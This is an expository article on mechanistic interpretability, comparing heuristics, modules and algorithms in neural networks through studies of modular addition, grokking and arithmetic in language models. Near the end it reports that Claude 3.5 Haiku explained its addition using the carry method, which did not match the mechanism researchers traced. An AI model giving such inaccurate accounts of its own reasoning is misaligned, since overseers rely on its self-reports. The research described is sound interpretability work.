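# Modules and heuristics inside trained neural networks, and what they mean for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

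## What modules, heuristics and algorithms are, and how researchers look for them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. Nobody writes down a method for doing the task. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers only have to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

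Training therefore shapes what a network outputs on examples like those in the training data, but does not determine how the network computes those outputs. Two networks can give identical answers on such inputs but compute them in different ways. The difference may show only on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data (inputs that resemble it are in distribution). Mechanistic interpretability is the field in which researchers try to find out how a given network computes its outputs, partly in the hope of predicting how it will behave in situations nobody has tested.

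### The parts of a network

A neural network is made up of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number, usually after one more simple step such as replacing a negative total with zero.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer takes this list as input and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the position after "47 + 38 =" can receive information about both numbers. Blocks of neurons, called MLPs, then process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

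Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that many neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap and can interfere. Removing a single neuron may therefore damage several functions at once.

### Three ways to add two numbers

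Suppose a network can add any two whole numbers below 100 and outputs 85 for 47 + 38. At least three mechanisms would explain this.

The network could contain a lookup table, with 10,000 stored answers, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

A network could also add 47 and 38 by combining two heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that applies to a limited set of inputs and favours certain answers. One rule rounds each number to the nearest five, which gives 45 + 40 = 85, and favours every answer from 81 to 89. The other uses only the last digits. Since 7 + 8 ends in 5, it favours 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. The only answer that both rules favour is 85. Neither rule gives the answer alone, but together they are right on every sum in the training range. This is because rounding changes each number by at most two, so the true total is always within four of the estimate, and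 the nine candidate answers all have different last digits. A bag of heuristics is a network with hundreds of such rules, whose separate contributions add up to the answer with no overall procedure directing them.

Finally, the network could do column addition the way children learn it: 7 + 8 is 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1, and then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. This is a unified algorithm, a single procedure that applies the same steps to every input of the task.

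No test on numbers below 100 can distinguish these three networks, but their answers to 147 + 238 can differ widely. The lookup table has no entry for this sum, but the network still outputs something. If its table depends only on the last two digits of each number, it outputs 85, as it does for 47 + 38. In the network with two heuristics, the last-digit rule still works, but the size rule developed on totals up to 198. If its estimate stays at the top of that range, the network outputs 195, the nearest number ending in 5. The network that does column addition needs one more column, 1 + 2 = 3, and outputs the correct answer, 385.

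Knowing whether a network uses heuristics or an algorithm isn't enough to predict how it will handle larger numbers; the details matter too. Heuristics would correctly give 145 + 240 = 385 if their size rule happened to extend smoothly to bigger numbers, while a network that does column addition with components for exactly two columns has nothing to handle a third. A real network's details can also be mixed. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers and found that it worked on the digits in parallel streams, rather like columns, but used different algorithms for different digit positions. It also had unusually high error on one rare kind of sum.

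### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar because its numbers are larger than any in the training data, or because it combines familiar numbers in a new way. If the training data had included every pair below 100 except 47 + 38, the lookup table would have no entry for that sum, but the two heuristics and column addition would still produce 85. Handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training is called compositional generalization. A bag of heuristics can do this well and still fail on larger numbers.

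A network can also create unfamiliar inputs for itself when it plays a game, moves through a maze or writes text one token at a time, because its earlier outputs help create the situations it must respond to next. One odd move can lead to a position that almost never occurred in the training data, where the next output is less reliable, and the errors can accumulate. Even in addition, a network that writes the answer to 47 + 38 from left to right and starts with a 9 must continue from a partial answer that no correct training example contains. Ordinary tests can miss such states because the testers choose only the starting inputs and the system generates the rest.

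### Modules

A module is a part of a network that does one job largely independently of the rest. Networks with or without modules can use either heuristics or algorithms. For example, a network could have separate modules for addition and subtraction that each use a lookup table, or it could spread a single algorithm over all its layers.

Researchers use the word "module" in two senses. A structural module is a group of neurons with dense connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. The usual measure of this structure, written Q, compares how strongly the connections cluster with the clustering expected in a randomly connected network. A functional module is a part of the network with a distinct job, however it is wired.

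The classic evidence for functional modules comes from patients with brain damage. Damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. This is a double dissociation, in which damage to each of two parts harms a different function and spares the other. A single dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one function and spares another, is weaker evidence because the harmed function may be the harder of the two and fail first under any damage.

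One might expect structure to be a decent guide to function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on a small network with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The correct output also depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed, so the modules had to share roughly one bit of information. The experimenters varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were active. In this design

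Q = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)),

which runs from 0, when every possible connection is active, to 0.5, when none is. Even with Q above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the connections between modules were active, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only close to the maximum. It was stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, and weaker when one digit was informative about the other. This was a toy network, but it is enough to show that clusters in the wiring don't guarantee separate functions.

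Double dissociation also has critics. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes a long-standing concern that the inference is valid only if one already assumes the brain is modular, and Béna and Goodman point to work showing that damaging one site at a time can give misleading results. Researchers who study artificial networks are better placed here than neurologists because they can damage any part of a network, undo the damage, and compare the result with damage to randomly chosen parts.

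### How researchers look inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state. For the addition network, a researcher could record the residual stream on thousands of sums and train a probe to detect whether there is a carry. If the probe works on new sums, the information is present in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on internal states with no causal connection to the output, and recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

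To test whether a network uses a component, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they remove the component, or replace its output with zero or an average, and see what changes. If ablating a group of neurons ruins the last digit of an answer but leaves its approximate size intact, those neurons matter for the last digit. However, the component may never normally output zero, so later layers may fail only because they received an unusual input. Redundancy can instead hide a component's importance, because some attention heads do little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, which would make an important head look less than a third as important as it is.

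Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output with its output on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
3. Check whether the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
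4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a component that shifts the output when patched is involved in processing the landmark. Components that detect English text do the same thing in both runs, so patching them should change little.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal activations into an altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If the answer depends on A and B together, breaking either one ruins it, but restoring just one does nothing. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking just one does nothing, so a researcher who only breaks them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

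Patching one component at a time generally can't show how components interact. If a head adds 0.5 to a score, for example, single patches generally can't establish whether it would still add 0.5 after an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how much remains unknown in an idealized case, where two components are linearly connected and the output is a cubic polynomial of their values. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching each component separately gives only seven independent constraints, which leaves 30% of the polynomial's degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, the figure is 71.4%. Interactions matter for distinguishing heuristics from algorithms, because the contributions in a bag of heuristics simply add up, while the effect of one step in a procedure usually depends on another.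 When Kadu and colleagues changed two connected heads in the language model GPT-2 small, the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, a result they treat as exploratory.

Patching experiments often produce a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. A good circuit should be faithful (it reproduces the whole network's behaviour), minimal (it has no unnecessary parts) and complete (it leaves out nothing that matters). In practice, circuits fall short of this. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a circuit can match the network well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs. A task can also have more than one valid circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this non-uniqueness as a known property of circuits whose parts are whole components such as attention heads.

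Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the prompts used in the experiment. This is the main limit on using them to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher who finds a circuit using sums below 100 has to work out how the same components respond to larger numbers, or repeat the experiment with larger numbers, before drawing conclusions about 147 + 238.

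### Two opposed views of what networks learn

There are two general views of what training tends to produce. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes one of them, the "Heuristics Hypothesis". It holds that a network is best understood as a large collection of simple local functions, such as small lookups and if-then rules, and that the network generalizes by combining them in ways that were absent from training. The evidence includes the finding that language models do arithmetic with heuristics, even though few tasks are more algorithmic. The post predicts that future systems will become very good at some things while staying bad at others.

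Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues nearly the opposite. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data, where a program is a solution composed of simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. One example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and those back to detectors for shapes and edges. The same edge detectors also help detect faces and buildings, a kind of sharing that a lookup table lacks.

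Both views are hard to refute. The 2024 post concedes that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if there is no limit on their number. Furman concedes that clean, complete results like the best-known ones are very rare, but denies that messy ones count against the hypothesis. Furman draws an analogy with the microprocessor of an old games console, which runs programs but would look like a mess to neuroscientists who could only probe and destroy single transistors. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from messy results that a network has no program, but it isn't evidence that the network has one. The cases studied so far are also weak evidence for either view, because simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures, as the 2024 post acknowledges, and because researchers have mostly picked tasks that looked easy to study, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

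The two pictures also overlap more than their titles suggest. A logic gate is a very simple rule that takes one or two bits and outputs one. Five gates make a full adder, which takes the two binary digits in a column plus a carry and outputs the digit to write and the next carry. A chain of full adders, one per column, can add any two binary numbers with no more digits than the chain has adders. Every part of the chain would count as a heuristic in the 2024 post's broad sense, which allows one heuristic's output to feed into another, yet the whole is a general procedure. So finding simple parts in a network doesn't show that it lacks an algorithm. The adder differs from the pair of rules that produced 195 in how its parts are connected. Each column's carry goes into the next column, whereas the size rule and the last-digit rule act on the answer separately.

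## A small network that learned modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The task has become a standard test case in interpretability because its mathematics is well understood and every possible pair of inputs fits in a small table.

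Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads and a block of 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is represented by one of 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

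The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report this delayed improvement, which it called grokking. In the 113-number network, grokking depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, or on some similar pressure towards small weights.

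### The Clock algorithm

When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it turned numbers into angles and added the angles. Later researchers named this the Clock algorithm. It uses a frequency w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, w is 30°, the angle between one hour and the next. The sum 9 + 5 then takes three steps:

1. Convert each number to an angle and represent it by its cosine and sine. The 9 becomes 270°, or (0, −1), and the 5 becomes 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5).
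2. Combine the two with the trigonometric identities for a sum of angles:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
 This gives (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of 420°, or equivalently 60°. The wrapping around happens automatically.
3. Score every candidate answer c by how closely its own angle matches:
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
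 The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the clock, scores −1.

The correct answer always scores highest, but its lead over the runner-up is just 0.13 on a 12-hour clock and 0.0015 with 113 numbers, so a small error could change the result. A second frequency helps because different wrong answers score close to the correct one. With k = 5, each hour is 150° from the next, so if the correct answer is 2, its neighbours 1 and 3 score −0.87, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 7 and 9. Adding the two sets of scores gives the correct answer a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1.

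The network relied on five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 places away, scores about 2.6. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's error became much larger. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, so the remainder was evidently noise.

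### The Pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the Clock requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, but a network with fixed attention needs another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained such a network to add modulo 59 and found that it averaged the two points on the circle.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 is in the direction of 7, half way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is simply 1, directly opposite 7. Both pairs add up to 2, and in fact every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network therefore has to find the right line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The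 regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza, hence the name. The resulting score for answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it shrinks to zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, so a single Pizza circle can't be used to distinguish 9 + 3 from 8 + 2. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but the factor falls to about 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite.

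Using several circles with different frequencies also solves this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and its errors were concentrated at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention, which they classified as a Clock, got every pair right with the same number.

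Neither algorithm is inevitable. Of the one-layer transformers in this study that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only about 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse.

### One algorithm or several

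The Chinese remainder theorem gives a way to describe both algorithms at once. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Solving the two smaller problems therefore solves the larger one, but this works only because 91 is 7 × 13, and the primes 59 and 113 can't be split this way.

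McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency picks out a set of answers that are close together on its own circle. The correct answer is in every set and a wrong answer is usually in only some of them, so the wrong answer's total score is lower. In support, they found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and they proved that about this many are enough. They also found that with modulus 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact remainder classes.

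This account covers many kinds of network because it leaves out how the weights compute each set, but those details still matter for predicting errors. For example, Pizza and Clock circles both fit the account, but only the Pizza circle is weak on opposite pairs.

The Clock and Pizza methods may differ less than they first seemed to. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, along with hundreds of new ones. In both Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to the neurons formed the filled disc that results from averaging two points on a circle, and the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice. This is compatible with most of the earlier evidence, because Nanda and colleagues analysed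 the neurons' outputs, after the step that replaces negative totals with zero, and that step can create the products the Clock needs. The Clock's formula still summarises the final scores in the 113-number network well, but it may not describe the steps that lead to them.

Either way, each frequency has something like a module of its own. In the 113-number network, a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, and each group of neurons affected the scores almost entirely through its own frequency. The groups' contributions add up, as in a bag of heuristics. The last-digit rule that helped find 47 + 38 works the same way, since a last digit is a remainder after division by 10. But unlike a typical heuristic, each group carries out the same steps on every pair of numbers. The network is best described as running one algorithm several times in parallel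 at different frequencies. Because the groups don't have separate jobs, damaging one makes answers less certain in general instead of eliminating one type of sum, although in a Pizza network the harm is greater for some differences between the two numbers than for others.

### Memorized answers alongside the general method

The network trained on addition modulo 113 memorized its training pairs before it generalized. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by testing saved copies of the network with only the five frequencies, and then with everything except those five. Memorization dominated for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the general circuit grew steadily, while the error on both training and held-out pairs hardly changed. Held-out accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers.

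Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, observed a similar mismatch in 20 smaller networks. During a period of training they had chosen in advance, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training error varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training replaces memorization, even though it already works, because the general circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit, although it takes longer to learn. Memorization needs larger weights with every additional training pair, while the general circuit doesn't. There should therefore be a critical amount of training data below which memorization needs smaller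 weights than the general circuit.

Varma and colleagues used the theory to make predictions, which they then confirmed. They took networks that had learned the whole table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. This threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also trained 200 networks with amounts of data slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy on held-out pairs, including one at 83%, as expected if both circuits remain and neither dominates. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because others have seen grokking without any weight decay.

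*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct evidence that memorized answers and a general rule can coexist in one network. The researchers trained networks on half of the addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The random answers followed no rule, so the networks could learn them only by memorizing them. Without weight decay, a network learned nearly all the false answers and still added almost every held-out pair correctly.

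Doshi and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how regularly their weights rose and fell from one number to the next. When they removed the least regular neurons first, the network lost the memorized false answers but stayed highly accurate on held-out pairs. Removing the most regular neurons first had the opposite effect. This double dissociation is good evidence of two functional modules in one network, though the corrupted data made both unusually likely to form. With enough weight decay, the memorizing neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the true sums even for training examples with false answers.

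### How much held-out pairs can reveal

Near-perfect accuracy on held-out pairs rules out a plain lookup table, but it is a weak test of unfamiliar inputs. In the 113-number experiment, each number appeared as the first term of about 34 training pairs and as the second term of about 34. Each answer and each difference between the two terms also appeared about 34 times. The held-out pairs were therefore new combinations of familiar parts, scattered at random among the training pairs. About 30% of them appeared in the training set in reverse order. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan allowed for this by separately measuring accuracy on pairs whose reverse was also missing from training, and all 20 of their one-layer transformers met a criterion that included this measure.

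The network has no input symbol for 114, so researchers can't make the test harder by using larger numbers. They can instead hold out a whole region of the table. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan analysed a split of this kind, in which the training set contains the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p. With p = 13, the nonzero squares are 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 12, so during training a network would never see a pair that differs by 2, or a number added to itself.

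They proved that for every prime from 101 upwards, a sufficiently wide network can go from zero to perfect accuracy on the held-out region while getting every training pair right throughout. However, the proof starts from specially constructed weights, which already include a group of neurons that add correctly and others that spoil the held-out answers until weight decay shrinks them. The theorem doesn't show that training from ordinary random weights would reach such a starting point. The split is also an easier test for some primes than for others. If the prime leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 103 does, the training set contains the reverse of every held-out pair, except pairs that add a number to itself.

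Pizza networks trained in the ordinary way have weak spots that depend on a − b, so a particularly informative test would be to hold out every pair with certain differences. With a random split, the training data include pairs at every difference, so training can add or adjust circles until the network handles them all. If some differences never occur in training, the loss doesn't directly push the network to handle them, and it could fail there even though its method is general in form.

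## How large language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. Unlike the networks that learned modular addition, they use the same weights for arithmetic as for grammar, facts and everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models and concluded that each does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm or stored answers. In their account, these heuristics are thousands of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers a little more likely.

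The four models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers gave them prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and looked only at the next token. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it has to produce the whole answer, 158, in one pass through its layers.

### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the circuit. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with those from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38.

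Only a few attention heads in Llama3-8B matter for arithmetic. Three of them copy the first number, the operation and the second number to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with an average. The circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured as the correct answer's logit as a share of the highest logit and averaged over the four operations. Multiplication was the hardest to capture. Its circuit kept only 90%, even with 20 attention heads, where the other operations needed six.

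Most neurons in the later MLP layers were also unnecessary. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right, for a total of about 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit explains the model's successes better than its mistakes.

### How the heuristics combine on 226 − 68

A neuron's input weights determine which prompts activate it, and its output weights determine which answers it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore makes 31 candidate answers more likely, including the correct one, 158.

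Other neurons respond to a remainder (the result leaves 3 after division by 5), to a pattern of digits (the middle digit is 5), or to two equal numbers. In division, some neurons favour a small set of unrelated answers. Three rules of these kinds would be enough to single out 158:

1. The result leaves 3 after division by 5. Of the 31 candidates, this favours 153, 158, 163, 168, 173 and 178.
2. The result is even, which leaves 158, 168 and 178.
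3. The middle digit is 5, which leaves 158.

This illustration is simplified, because each rule in the model adds a little to the logits of the answers it favours rather than eliminating the others. The answer 158 wins because all four rules support it, while 168 and 153 each have the support of three. Many neurons contribute nothing here. For example, one in layer 29 is active when the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8, and one in layer 30 favours 0 when the two numbers are equal.

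Some heuristics depend on only one of the numbers. For example, a neuron in layer 17 responds during addition when either number has a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The answers it directly promotes make little sense, and Nikankin and colleagues think that such neurons supply information to later layers. The bag of heuristics therefore has some internal order, even though the last step simply adds up their contributions.

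The researchers sorted the neurons automatically. For each neuron and heuristic, they compared the prompts the heuristic should apply to with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron was most active or most helpful. If at least 60% matched, they assigned the neuron to the heuristic. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. This result shows that the neurons respond to regular patterns, but it is weaker evidence that the heuristics describe those patterns correctly, because the researchers compiled the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, the list includes many possible ranges and remainders, and a neuron can match several heuristics.

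### Testing the heuristics

If the heuristics produce the answers, removing one should mainly harm the sums it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons assigned to each heuristic in turn and retested the model on 100 prompts that fitted the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the matching prompts started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on the other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer and partly because some neurons fail to respond to prompts that they should respond to.

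In a second experiment, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to a single prompt and removed the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics. Researchers can therefore use the list of heuristics to predict which neurons a given sum depends on.

The heuristic account is less useful for predicting which problems the model will get wrong. With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. In a comparison of 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. Those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer on the wrong prompts, but the comparison left out how strongly they supported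 the model's wrong answer.

Pythia-6.9B has published checkpoints (copies saved during training), so the researchers could look for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced, as the general circuit replaced memorized answers in modular addition. They found none. Between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, more and more of the final heuristic neurons appeared, and at every checkpoint, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. However, step 23,000 was the first checkpoint with relatively good arithmetic, so the researchers would have missed a mechanism that appeared and disappeared before then. Even at the end of training, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on these prompts.

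### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and argued that all three use the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by treating them as angles on circles. With longer prompts that included instructions, GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

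Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so circles alone aren't enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models also represent a number's size along a line. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, and the models combine one line with four circles, whose periods are T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number a is therefore represented by nine quantities: a itself, plus

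cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for each of the four periods. On the circle with period 10, 47 is at position 7 and 38 is at position 8, so their sum is at position 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at position 85. The number 185 has the same position on all four circles, but it is much further along the line.

To test this, they fitted the nine quantities to GPT-J's residual stream and patched the fitted version into a run with a different first number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real residual stream and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix also worked for subtraction, but a generic nine-number summary of the residual stream did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

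In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. This process is much closer to an algorithm because every sum goes through the same stages.

The important gap is in the middle stage, where Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine how the MLP layers turn two helices into one. They suggest that the layers use the trigonometric identities of the Clock. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a helix, which is good, and it is doubtful whether a pure Clock ever occurs, even in small networks. The helix for a + b also had less influence on the output in Llama than in the other two models.

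### Two paths for 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They followed features that they had extracted from the network's activity instead of single neurons, and found two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
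- The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method is very similar to the pair of heuristics that added 47 and 38 in the first section, except that the real model uses several overlapping estimates of size. Neither path needs an explicit carry, as long as the estimate is accurate to within about five. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

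The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that looks nothing like a sum. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the first volume came out. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A narrow rule can therefore be useful in a wide range of texts, provided that the rest of the model detects when addition is needed.

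### Do these accounts conflict?

The two accounts largely describe the same neurons in different terms. For example, a neuron's input might rise and fall with a period of 5 as a + b increases, peaking at 3, 8, 13 and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as reading the circle with period 5, while Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, a neuron with a period of 100 looks like a heuristic for a range of results. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves of this kind to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. When the fitted values replaced the real ones, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with those neurons alone.

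The two studies also concentrate on different stages. Calling a neuron a range heuristic describes which results it responds to, such as those between 150 and 180, but doesn't explain how it gets information about the result. The helix partly explains this for addition.

The removal experiments can't settle which description is better, since both predict the same outcome. If a model gets its answer from circles, removing only the neurons that peak at 3, 8 and 13 will damage sums with those results most, just as it would if the model used a bag of heuristics. But the two descriptions don't fully match, because the heuristics include remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, and the helix has no circles for these. The evidence also comes from somewhat different models, since the heuristics had the clearest effects in Llama 3 and the helix was easiest to trace in GPT-J.

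A third way to divide the work is by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity depends on the units, tens or hundreds of a sum, and found largely separate groups for each. They then transferred the activity of one group from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Transferring the activity of the units group from the second sum to the first should change the first answer to 573.

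In Llama3-8B, such transfers produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in Llama3-70B. When a transfer failed, the model mostly kept its original answer or changed more than one digit. The groups are therefore modules in the functional sense, but they are imperfect and very large, containing on average about 60% of the neurons in each layer studied in Llama3-8B.

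The model appears to handle carries outside the units group. When Baeumel and colleagues transferred the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The transfer brought over the new units digit but mostly left out the carry.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are parts of these digit groups. A small check of the most selective neurons supported this. A neuron that responds to even results belonged to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. If this holds more widely, the "bag of heuristics" is organized by digit.

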